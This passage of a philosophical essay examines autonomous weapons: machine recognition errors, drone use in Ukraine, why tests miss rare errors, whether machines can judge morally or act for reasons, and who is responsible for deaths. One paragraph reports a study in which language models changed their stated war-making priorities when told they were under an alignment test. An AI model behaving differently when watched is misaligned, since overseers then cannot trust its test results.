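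Testing newer models poses a further difficulty. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He set each of five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to high or low, and gave each model every combination ten times. He then repeated the experiment with an added sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values.

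Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian victims had the most influence on 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support, not because they all gave more weight to civilians. Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone, and starting a war is a different decision from choosing a target. But one sentence was enough to change the models' priorities here, and an army that approves a model on its test results is relying on it to use the same priorities in the field.

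### Recognition outside familiar conditions

The language models in these studies worked from descriptions written by people, but a weapon has to rely on sensors, and recognition software can do much worse when conditions change. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental program for finding missiles. The program had worked with images of a single missile seen at an angle. Given images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence was 90%.

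That result casts doubt on a popular proposal to have the weapon contact a human whenever it is unsure. The Air Force program was most overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, which is when a weapon would most need human help. Sparrow objected more broadly that if we cannot trust a machine to make a judgment, we cannot trust it to recognize when its judgment is unreliable. That is too strong as a general rule, because a forecaster may be poor at predicting rain and still know quite accurately how often he is wrong.

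An enemy will also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. The military analyst Paul Scharre describes how US Marines spent several days walking around in front of a detection system to train it to recognise people. Eight of them then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted across the open ground, two crept along under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree.

Recognition has improved since these tests, and a system with more general intelligence would probably flag a moving box as suspicious. But the enemy can also get better at deception. Soldiers who capture one of the machines can test disguises on it until one works, and that disguise should then work on every copy. They might also learn which cues make the machine fire and arrange for civilians to display them.

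### What the drones in Ukraine have shown

Reports from Ukraine suggest that machines are now good at the early steps, such as spotting a target. In an October 2026 report for Radio Svoboda, Kuzakov and Martyshchenko quote a description of AI that spots a target from a kilometre away and marks it with a little square when the operator may not see it. The description comes from an enthusiastic user and is not a measurement, but it fits the rapid spread of such software. Spotting a truck at that distance does not establish who is driving it.

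The Ukrainian arms maker who says his drones killed soldiers autonomously describes a weapon that did not classify its targets at all. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of the area where his company launched them, according to the military news site SOFX. The crew had no video link, and drones with human operators went in afterwards to look for the results, which he said were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". If only soldiers were in the area, the attack respected distinction, because the people who chose the area had already made that judgment for the drones. Their judgment would have been wrong if a medic's van had been there, or a family coming back for its belongings.

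The Russian drone that hit a wall at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station failed in another way. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* identifies the dead as a 19-year-old student and two men in their forties. Better steering might have saved them, but a drone that flew perfectly into a propane tank at a city petrol station could easily have killed more people. Nothing published about the drone suggests that it could estimate civilian harm, so better recognition would have made it more accurate but no more discriminating in the sense the law requires.

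The drone also shows that a weapon may lag far behind the best AI. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) shows its computer, a small Nvidia Jetson Orin module. A weapon that has to work without a radio link must carry its own computer, and a cheap drone cannot carry the hardware needed to run the most capable models. Johns and colleagues likewise chose mostly lightweight open models, because armies need quick answers from equipment in the field. A model in a data centre may therefore be able to work out that a column of cars is a funeral long before a model on a drone can.

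None of this gives an error rate. Calculating one would require records of how many attacks such drones made, whom they hit and whom they passed over, and the armies that hold those records have little reason to publish them.

### Why tests miss rare errors

Testing could in principle supply the missing error rate. Suppose an army wants to be 95% sure that its machine wrongly attacks someone in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. If the machine makes no mistakes, the army needs about 30,000 trials, because a machine that erred once in 10,000 encounters would have a 5% chance of passing them all (0.9999 to the power of 30,000). If it makes one mistake, the army needs about 47,000. By the same arithmetic, a perfect score on the 519 questions about military law would show only that the error rate was below about 0.6%, and only on questions of that kind.

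The trials also have to resemble combat. An army can drive trucks past a camera thousands of times, but it can't easily stage thousands of realistic scenes with wounded men, surrendering crews and children on tanks. Simulation is cheaper, but it includes only the situations its designers thought of. A software update or a change in enemy tactics may also invalidate the results of earlier trials.

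No soldier has passed 30,000 trials either. Armies trust soldiers partly because people have long experience of how other people fail. A frightened recruit at a checkpoint is dangerous in ways that a sergeant can anticipate. A machine-learning program may handle a hard case well and then fail at one that people find easy, so its past successes are a weaker guide to what it will do next than a soldier's are. In a February 2026 statement, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose models the US military uses, gave unreliability as a reason for refusing to supply them for fully autonomous weapons.

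### From the open sea to the city

The same machine can be acceptable in one place and disastrous in another, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a hypothetical machine correctly classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians. At a front with 950 fighters and 50 civilians, it marks about 940 fighters and an average of 0.5 civilians as targets. In a city district with 50 fighters among 10,000 people, it marks about 50 fighters and 100 civilians, so two out of three people on its target list are civilians. If its accuracy rose to 99.9%, about one in six people on the list would still be a civilian.

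Sparrow accepted much of this in 2016. He thought machines might distinguish military from civilian objects very reliably, perhaps better than people, in submarine warfare, in air combat, or against tanks and artillery in a defined area. Few civilians are present in these settings, and the targets have distinctive shapes and signals. A commander can also judge proportionality in advance for a patch of ocean over the next two hours, but in a city that judgment may become outdated when, for example, children leave school.

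Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, support a ban and share the worry about civilians, but they warn campaigners against resting their case on distinction. Better technology could make that argument obsolete, and until then it might lead only to a rule confining the weapons to places such as the high seas.

The warning was sound. The objection has failed as a claim that machines can never tell military equipment from civilian, and ignorance of the law is no longer much of an obstacle. It has weakened on proportionality, since models can at least reason about the considerations involved, but nobody has shown that a weapon can weigh them reliably in a crowded street. The objection is strongest where a machine has to recognise surrender and injury. Sparrow noted that choosing an area without civilians does not solve this problem. For example, a trench that holds only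 enemy soldiers will have wounded men in it after the first strike.

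## Whether a machine can judge morally and act for the right reasons

Suppose engineers build a weapon that can recognise every wounded or surrendering man in the trench. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that something would still be wrong with letting it kill. They make two objections, which are meant to hold however capable the weapon becomes. The first is that a machine cannot make moral judgments, and the second is that it cannot kill for the right reasons, even when it kills the right person. Strawser also defends a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft, so he does not object to military technology in general.

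The three say there is a strong reason against these weapons, but they do not call for an absolute ban, because other reasons could outweigh it if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. They also assume a machine that is very good at choosing targets but cannot play chess or hold a conversation, and has no beliefs, desires or experiences.

### The argument that ethics cannot be codified

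The first objection goes like this:

1. A machine can make moral judgments only if someone can reduce moral judgment to a complete set of rules.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgment to a complete set of rules.
3. Machines therefore cannot make moral judgments.

To get from there to weapons, we need a further premise: whoever decides to kill in war must be able to judge morally.

The second premise has a long history. In 1979 the philosopher John McDowell argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes strike us as wrong. Suppose an army tells its soldiers to hold fire when an enemy raises his hands, then adds an exception for men who raise their hands while a comrade behind them takes aim. A patrol then meets a boy with his hands up who is plainly trying to get out of the way of a gunman behind him. The army can write another exception for the boy, but the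 soldiers saw that the rule was wrong before that exception existed.

Jonathan Dancy goes further and thinks that general principles play no part in moral judgment, because a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another. This view is called moral particularism. The fact that an enemy soldier is running may be a reason to spare him, but if he is running towards a machine gun, it may be a reason to fire. Someone who believes in rules will reply that the real reason in both cases is how much of a threat he is. But a particularist can answer that whether a threat is a reason to kill also depends on the case. On the revisionist account of war, a man who threatens you because you are attacking his village has given you no reason to kill him.

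Few philosophers accept all of this, but many accept the weaker claim that moral rules do not remove the need for judgment, which would support the argument nearly as well. John Stuart Mill, who believed in a single supreme principle of morality, wrote that nobody can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. W. D. Ross thought that when duties conflict, we can only study the situation until we form a considered opinion about which matters more. Even a philosopher who defines right action by rules may think that it takes imagination to see whether a rule applies. A second rule about when to apply the first would not help, because someone would have to apply that one too. The rule of proportionality forbids "excessive" harm, so someone must likewise judge whether the harm in a given case is excessive.

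### Machines that learn from cases

The first premise has held up less well. The legal scholar John Danaher points out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) that Purves and colleagues say little in its defence. They rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that a computer must work from a list of instructions and that no list could capture the unspoken knowledge people use when they act skilfully. Arkin's ethical governor fits that description, since it had no other way to decide a case that its list of prohibitions and its table of acceptable harm left out.

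With machine learning, nobody has to write such a list. Programmers give the program many cases with people's verdicts on them, and it adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until its verdicts match. Noah Goodall has proposed training driverless cars this way, on recordings of real crashes and near misses that people have scored as morally better or worse. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests doing the same with battlefield recordings, and says the first premise rests on an outdated picture of AI. A program that learns chess, for example, becomes sensitive to its king's safety without anyone stating a rule about it.

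A defender of the premise can answer that the trained program still follows rules, since it only does arithmetic, one step after another. That is true, but McDowell was writing about principles that a person could state and then apply. The argument works only if "rules" means the same thing in both premises. If it means moral principles, the first premise is false of machines that learn. If it means any procedure at all, including a billion multiplications, McDowell's hard cases do not support the second premise. Brain cells presumably obey the laws of chemistry, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot judge morally.

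The same ambiguity affects later versions of the objection. *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (Bellaby, 2021) concludes that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them. *Double Elevation* gives a lawyer's version, calling for a law of war that is "irreducible to algorithm" and leaves room for emotion and imagination. Neither conclusion follows just because people cannot write down everything they know about right and wrong, since a machine may learn what nobody wrote down.

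Purves and colleagues allow that they could be mistaken, but argue that if they are right, their objection applies to every future machine as well as present ones. Danaher accepts that this would make the objection non-contingent, but he isn't certain its premises are true. He also warns that claims about what AI can never do "have a tendency to be disproven", which the last ten years have mostly confirmed.

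### How good the answers are

Language models offer the best test so far of what machines can learn about morality from examples. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who had answered them in The Ethicist, his advice column in The New York Times. Americans rated both sets of answers and, on average, found GPT-4o's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

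This result is striking because nobody gave the program a complete moral code. But the study measured what readers liked, and they may like an answer because it is fluent and considerate. Advice columns also deal mostly with families, friends and money, and the columnist has a week to reply.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where breaking a moral rule would have produced a better outcome, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. In a second study, with 474 participants, most of the models, unlike the people, tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, so rewording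 it could reverse their advice. The biases towards inaction and towards answering "no" appeared again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit and 491 participants.

A model's tendency to answer "no" would not always make a weapon hold fire, though a preference for doing nothing may sound desirable. Answering "no" spares the target if the software asks whether to attack, but kills him if it asks whether to call off an attack already under way. An officer who gave opposite orders depending on how the question was phrased would soon be removed from command.

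It may be possible to correct these biases. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a raw language model into a helpful chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning was the likely cause. The models also dated from around 2024, and those of late 2026 are much more capable, though not necessarily better at ethics. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested moral reasoning in *MoReBench*, a set of 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 criteria that experts thought good reasoning should meet, such as noticing the considerations that mattered and weighing them against one another. A model's size and its scores in mathematics, coding and science were poor predictors of how well it did. General intelligence may therefore improve faster than moral judgment, at least for a time.

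Chupilkin's experiment on starting wars, which included much newer models, gives another reason for caution. The models changed their priorities when he told them they were taking a test. But people also behave better when they think someone is watching, so this alone doesn't show that the models lack moral judgment.

These studies largely refute the first argument as a claim about the verdicts machines can reach. Machines give sensible answers to moral questions that no rulebook covers, and these are often as good as ordinary people's answers, though less consistent than an army would need. That leaves the claim that a machine can give such answers without understanding them.

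### Answers without understanding

"Moral judgment" can mean any judgment that has moral consequences, such as a decision about who gets a kidney. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Jacob Sparks uses the term more strictly, to mean stepping back from whatever you want or have been told to pursue, asking whether it would be good, and letting the answer change what you do. A machine that has learned to predict people's verdicts doesn't do this, because its goal is to match those verdicts and it has no way of evaluating whether that goal is good.

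If someone in 1780 had trained a machine on the opinions of respectable shipowners, it would have learned to answer questions about honest weights, fair wages and the treatment of slaves exactly as they did. By the standard of its training, it would have made no mistakes. But a shipowner could still wonder whether the slave trade was wrong, as a few did.

Today's language models are in a better position than that machine, because they were trained on the writings of abolitionists as well as shipowners. If asked whether the majority might be wrong about something, a model will give arguments. It may be reflecting, or it may be producing the kind of text that reflective people write, and we can't tell which from its words alone. Sparks sees no reason to think that machines capable of real moral judgment are impossible to build, but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build them.

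Behaviour can provide some evidence of understanding. If a machine grasped why a fact mattered, its verdict should change when that fact changed, but not when only the wording did. The models that Cheung and colleagues tested did poorly by that standard. A later model might pass every such test, and someone could still insist that it understood nothing because it felt nothing. That objection would be about the machine's lack of consciousness, and no longer about whether ethics has too many exceptions for a machine to learn. Purves and colleagues leave open what moral judgment requires, but mention as possible requirements consciousness, practical wisdom, and the ability to adjust principles and verdicts about cases until the two fit together. A machine without experiences might be able to do the last of these.

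It is also unclear how much a machine's moral understanding matters to the people in the line of fire. Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. A soldier makes an empirical mistake if he takes a camera for a gun, a moral mistake if he has all the facts but weighs them wrongly, and a practical mistake if he judges correctly but shoots a moment too late and hits someone else. Purves and colleagues accept that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers. Danaher imagines a soldier of sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads what he sees, and a machine that cannot use moral reasons but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. The people living nearby would have good reason to prefer the machine.

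The philosopher Susanne Burri, quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, says a machine doesn't have to be a sophisticated moral thinker if a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise conditions sufficient to make killing permissible. The commander does the moral thinking beforehand, and the machine checks whether the conditions hold. This should work for a submarine in an empty ocean, but less well in a trench, where it takes judgment to recognise that a man is surrendering.

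### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues don't rest their case on mistakes. Their second argument would apply to a weapon that never made any:

1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war must do it for the right reasons.
2. A machine does not act for reasons.
3. Something is therefore wrong when a machine decides to kill, even if it kills the right person.

The second premise depends on the difference between a cause and a reason. A smoke alarm sounds because there is smoke, but the smoke is not the alarm's reason for sounding. Many philosophers think that to act for a reason, you must want something and believe that the act will help to bring it about. Others think that you must take some consideration to count in favour of the act. Both views require a mind, and the argument rests on the assumption that the machine lacks one. The machine may fire because a man is carrying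 a rocket launcher, but on this view the rocket launcher is only a cause of its firing, not its reason.

The first premise comes from the just war tradition. A state that goes to war needs a just cause, such as defence against an invader, and it must fight for that cause rather than use it as an excuse to seize an oilfield. Philosophers call this second requirement right intention. It usually applies to governments, but Augustine and Thomas Aquinas also cared about the individual soldier's state of mind. Purves and colleagues extend it to each decision to kill, and they support the extension with two imaginary soldiers.

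The first is a sociopath. He doesn't see harm to others as a reason not to do something, though he takes no pleasure in causing it. His country is defending itself against an invasion, and he joins the army, perhaps because he likes following orders. He kills scores of enemy soldiers without ever breaking the rules of distinction and proportionality, and he is effective precisely because killing doesn't trouble him.

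The second soldier is a racist who has long wanted to murder people of a certain ethnicity and has held back only because he would be caught. Then a country where most people belong to that group invades his own. He enlists eagerly and obeys the same rules as the sociopath. Every enemy he kills is a lawful target, but he kills each of them out of hatred.

Most people find both soldiers disturbing. Neither kills anyone whom a decent soldier would have had to spare, so, on this argument, we must be disturbed by why they kill. If so, sending machines should disturb us too, because, like the sociopath, they are unmoved by the deaths they cause.

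The example of the racist is more vivid, but it supports the argument less. The racist acts for bad reasons, while a machine, on the argument's own premises, acts for none. Hatred makes a killing worse, but it doesn't follow that having no motive does too. We don't think worse of a falling rock, which also has no motive, than of a murderer.

The sociopath is the better match, so the argument depends on why he makes us uneasy. Part of the reason is surely distrust. A man who is unmoved by suffering may follow the rules this year and burn a village next year if someone orders him to. The example stipulates that he won't, but it is hard to dispel a sensible fear by stipulation. He would also behave differently from a decent soldier within the law. He would shoot the man washing at the stream every time, because mercy would never occur to him. That is a real concern and it applies to machines,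 but it is about whom they kill. The argument was supposed to show that something is wrong even when the choice of victim is beyond reproach.

The same paper also makes an argument about policy. Armies can't screen out every sociopath, and we tolerate the few who get in. We would feel differently about a government that deliberately recruited thousands of sociopaths to fight, and buying autonomous weapons would be a similar policy. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, replies that the resemblance is intentional, since armies want weapons that follow directions precisely, without a moral sense that could interfere. This is probably right about what armies want, but it is a weak defence because a general could give the same reason for recruiting sociopaths.

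### A bad motive and a wrong act

The philosopher Nathan Wood replies in *Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) that the two soldiers may show only that some people are bad, not that they act wrongly. He argues that Purves and colleagues confuse what makes a person morally good with what makes an act morally good.

Suppose a police marksman has a hostage-taker in her sights. He is about to kill a child, and shooting him is the only way to stop him. She also loathes him because he once crippled her brother, and she fires out of revenge. Her colleagues might be horrified to learn this, and they might take away her rifle, but she still should have fired. She didn't wrong the hostage-taker by shooting him for the wrong reason, because he had made himself liable to be shot by anyone in a position to do it.

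Purves and colleagues could answer that a motive can change what an act is. In an example they borrow, a man who gives Mary flowers acts generously if he wants to cheer her up, and spitefully if he wants to make her boyfriend jealous. They also observe that we care about a police officer's intentions even when she is on duty. Both points are fair. But we can call the gift spiteful without thinking that he had a duty not to give it, and we can care about the officer's intentions because they indicate how she will behave next time.

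The paper also says that its objection can be restated in terms of moral worth, which an act has when it is done for the reasons that make it right. This seems to me to concede too much if the objection is meant to forbid anything, because an act can lack moral worth without being wrong. Immanuel Kant's shopkeeper gives honest change only because it is good for business, so his honesty has no moral worth, but his customers have no grounds for complaint.

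The restatement therefore makes the objection easier to accept and less able to rule anything out.

A more modest requirement may survive this reply. Steinhoff (2020) argues in *The indispensable mental element of justification and the failure of purely objectivist just war theories* that a person who uses force must have a justified true belief that the conditions for using it hold. Suppose a man shoots a stranger for fun, and the stranger turns out to have been about to set off a bomb. The shooter saved lives, but he had no justification, because he didn't know about the bomb. The racist soldier passes this test, since he knows that the men he shoots are invaders. A machine without beliefs cannot pass it by itself, so a human would have to hold the belief.

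If machines have no reasons, they cannot act for the wrong reasons any more than for the right ones. Two of the original authors later acknowledged this in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, where Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede that the objection "cuts both ways". If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour the machines. In *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), the philosopher Garry Young goes further and prefers weapons that cannot act for the wrong reasons even to soldiers who will probably act for the right ones. As far as reasons go, he thinks only ideal soldiers would be preferable to machines.

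Whether Young is right depends on how much worse it is to kill out of hatred than to kill for no reason. Suppose one soldier in five kills out of hatred and the other four for the right reasons, and a machine's killing, done for no reason, counts as one unit of wrong. Replacing the soldiers with machines then reduces the total wrong only if a killing out of hatred counts as more than five units. Someone who thinks the two kinds of killing are about equally bad should still prefer the soldiers. Nobody can measure such units or find out why most soldiers fire, so the comparison is unlikely to settle what an army should do.

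### Whether commanders can supply the reasons

A machine might not need reasons of its own if the people who send it have good ones. Dombrovszki points out that armies work through a chain of command, and thinks it may be enough for commanders to give orders with the right intention. We already accept something like this for artillery, where the gunner may know only a map reference and the reason for firing is largely that of the officer who chose the target.

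The reply works when the commander's reason covers everyone the machine will kill. Suppose she sends drones to attack tanks of a certain type for the next two hours, in an area where only the invading army has them. She doesn't know which crews will die, but she has a reason that applies to each of them: they are driving tanks into her country. She also has the justified belief that Steinhoff asks for. Now suppose one crew has climbed out of its tank and is walking away with raised hands. Her reason no longer applies to them, so if a drone kills them, it does so for no reason that anyone has.

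So commanders can supply the reasons for a narrow task, but those reasons stop applying in the same situations where Burri's proposal does. A more intelligent machine would help even if it had no reasons of its own. If it detected the raised hands and held fire, it would keep the killing within the limits of the commander's reasons.

Some scholars doubt that autonomous weapons make decisions at all. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (Robillard, 2017) argues that it makes no sense to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller also questions the word "decide", saying that the objection from moral judgment has to assume that an autonomous weapon decides something. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic reply in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) that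 even if machines don't decide as humans do, they change what is left for humans to decide. This matters in the case of the tank crew because, whatever we call the process inside the drone, the commander never considered whether to kill those particular men as they walked away.

### Missiles and mines

Missiles don't act for reasons either, and few people think this makes it wrong to fire one, so Purves and colleagues need to explain why an autonomous weapon is different. They answer that the person who fires a missile chooses whom to kill and can act for the right reasons, while an autonomous weapon makes that choice itself and has no reasons for it.

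This answer has an odd result for mines. Imagine a mine that can tell a soldier from a child and goes off only under the soldier. The authors accept that, because this mine chooses its victim, it faces a serious pro tanto objection that an ordinary mine doesn't. They add that sparing the children could outweigh the objection and would be a moral improvement.

It is hard to see why the objection should arise for a mine with a sensor that protects children. When an ordinary mine kills a farmer, nobody has chosen him or had a reason for killing him in particular. If that is what is wrong with the mine with the sensor, it is just as wrong with the ordinary one. If it isn't wrong with the ordinary mine, it seems strange that adding the sensor would make it wrong.

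Skerker and colleagues try to improve on this argument by dropping the demand that each killing have the right motive. They require instead that whoever chooses the target be capable of acting for moral reasons. They picture soldiers on both sides as having given one another permission to attack. A soldier gives this permission only to people who can understand what it means to take a life, and those people can't pass it on to a machine, just as someone with permission to read confidential documents can't send them to another firm. A missile officer on a submarine never sees his victims, but he can grasp that their lives matter to them as his does to him. A machine can't, because it has no life to value or death to fear, whereas even a sociopath values his own life.

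The change solves the problem that soldiers often kill from bad motives, because a soldier who hates his enemy may still be capable of better. But the new version depends on the idea that soldiers give permission to be killed, which they never actually do. A conscript might reasonably say that he gave nobody permission to kill him, and that if asked, he would have cared more about whether his attacker would notice him surrendering than about whether it understood death. The account is meant to explain why many people recoil from killer robots, and is not expected to convince those who reject its view of war.

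### If the machine had a mind

In 2015 it was natural to assume that an autonomous weapon would be both narrow and mindless. The best AI systems are no longer narrow, though the small computers on cheap drones still are. This greatly weakens the first argument, since a system that has learned from much of what people have written no longer depends on its programmers to foresee each case. It weakens the second argument less, because a machine can be good at many things and still have no reasons for doing any of them.

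How far greater intelligence helps a machine act for the right reasons depends on what having a reason requires. Purves and colleagues think it requires beliefs and desires, or something like them, and that these probably require consciousness. Other philosophers define a belief by its function, such as storing information about the world and using it to guide action. On that view, a sufficiently intelligent machine could hold its fire because a man is wounded, and this could be its reason in the full sense, whether or not it felt anything. Greater intelligence might then also answer the objection that machines cannot act for the right reasons. If having a reason requires experience, however, greater intelligence would not be enough by itself.

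Suppose a machine had a mind, understood why killing is grave, and killed only when it had good reason to. The right-reasons argument would then give no ground for preferring a human soldier. But a machine that can act for good reasons can also act for bad ones, so an army would have to consider its weapons' motives as well as their accuracy. The army might also owe something to the machine it sends to fight, a difficulty that Jenkins and Purves (2016) discuss in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*.

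## Who is responsible for a death the machine chose

A court can try a soldier who murders prisoners, but if a machine kills them, trying the machine seems pointless, and it may be unclear who should stand trial instead. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used this difficulty to argue against autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller reject his argument but still consider it the most important one against these weapons.

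### The bombed column

Sparrow imagines an unmanned aircraft under the control of an advanced artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine knows what it is doing. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it wants revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom we should charge here, and argues as follows:

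1. An army may use a kind of weapon only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly bear responsibility for deaths that the machine chose.
3. The commander who sent the machine cannot fairly bear it either.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. Armies therefore may not use such machines.

Sparrow insists on a responsible person partly because he thinks we owe our enemies enough respect for someone to answer for killing them. He also thinks their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were, and that the law of war would lose much of its force if courts had nobody to prosecute. He accepts that wars involve accidents for which nobody is to blame, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for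 which people they kill.

Programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes on that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

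Punishing the commander for a death the machine chose becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous, though she seems the obvious person to blame. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land off target, and we hold her responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning works for existing weapons. But if a machine, unlike a shell, really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence the choice without determining it.

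The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. An army could dock its wages, lock it up, give it electric shocks or destroy it. Sparrow thinks none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, and unless we would feel we had seriously wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. But losing a machine like that in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so the army would gain nothing by sending it instead.

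Sparrow thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would help only for a while, because armies that wait for approval will lose to armies that don't. Approval also may not settle who is responsible. If a pilot fires at an aircraft because software wrongly marked it as hostile, we still have to ask who is responsible for that mistake.

### Machines that go on learning

Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about learning machines in general. He says that people who use a machine as its manual describes are normally responsible for the results, while the manufacturer is responsible for anything the manual doesn't cover. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory doesn't fit this arrangement, because no manual can specify what it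 will do.

In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. She misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. The elevator was not simply defective either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible. He doubts that society can do without such machines, so he wants a way to deal with this gap in responsibility, both morally and legally.

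For Matthias, a responsibility gap requires only that people cannot predict or control what the machine does. Sparrow thinks the gap opens only when a weapon makes choices of its own. If the weapon is merely unpredictable, he thinks the commander is still responsible, as with artillery.

The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was far from that point. Whoever sent it there is responsible for the three deaths, even if he could not have predicted which tank or wall it would strike.

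### Child soldiers

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real choices, so his commander doesn't control him the way he would control a rifle. But the boy doesn't understand enough about what he is doing to deserve punishment for it. Sparrow finds armies of children especially terrifying because they can act intelligently without being morally responsible. His point isn't that children are unreliable, since a child assassin might kill the right person more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height.

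Children and future weapons therefore fall between tools and moral agents on his account:

| Autonomy | Examples | Who is responsible, according to Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | An artillery shell, a cruise missile | Whoever fires it |
| Enough to choose, but not to answer for the choice | A child soldier, a future autonomous weapon | Nobody, in fairness |
| Full | An adult soldier, a machine that we could blame and punish | The soldier or the machine |

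On this account, greater intelligence would move weapons from the first row to the second and so open the gap, but it would not by itself close the gap again. Sparrow says that a machine with far more tactical knowledge than any human could still be impossible to punish. He finds it hard to imagine machines leaving the second row, though he can easily imagine them entering it.

Simpson and Müller reply that child soldiers don't leave a gap in responsibility. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that fought in Uganda and neighbouring countries, abducted children and made them kill. Its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for those killings. Giving a child a task that demands an adult's judgment is negligent, like letting a learner drive alone. Simpson and Müller accept that a gap can exist when nobody has armed the children and sent them out to kill. In 1993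 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and murdered a toddler, James Bulger. If their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible.

Armies do arm autonomous weapons and send them out, so the reply holds as long as the weapons are poor. But arming children is negligent because everyone knows they make bad soldiers. Suppose a weapon has spared every surrendering soldier in 50,000 realistic trials, and then bombs the column. The officer who sent it was not negligent, and her position is roughly that of the two boys' parents. As the weapons improve, it becomes harder to blame her the way we blame Kony.

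### Blame, liability and explanation

People who disagree about the responsibility gap often mean different things by "responsible". Someone is morally to blame if she did wrong and deserves resentment or punishment for it. She is legally liable if a court can convict her or make her pay. She may also have a duty to explain what happened, and a duty to compensate the victims. A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. If a well-trained dog bites the postman for the first time, its owner is not to blame, but a court may still make her pay, and she owes the postman an explanation.

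*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses people who work with drone swarms, similarly separates four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody involved who can explain the decision, no explanation from the authorities to the public, or nobody who was aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. The paper also warns of the opposite danger, the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest the machine takes the blame for the whole organisation's failures. Finding somebody to blame is therefore not enough, because it may be the wrong person, such as a drone operator who had two seconds to approve a strike.

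### Whether the commander controls the harm

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that the commander has it. On his definition, she controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she did not.

An officer who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound controls whether it bombs the compound. If she instead sends the weapon to patrol a region and attack lawful targets, she does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because it might attack something else or nothing at all. But she does control whether the weapon puts people in the region at risk, because she could keep it on the ground.

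Himmelreich thinks that control over the risk is enough for responsibility. He imagines a killer who uses a machine to kill one of two people at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The killer wants somebody to die, though, whereas the officer doesn't want her weapon to bomb prisoners. So Himmelreich adds a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one of the rangers die. The commander may have done nothing wrong, but she still has to answer for her decision to take the risk.

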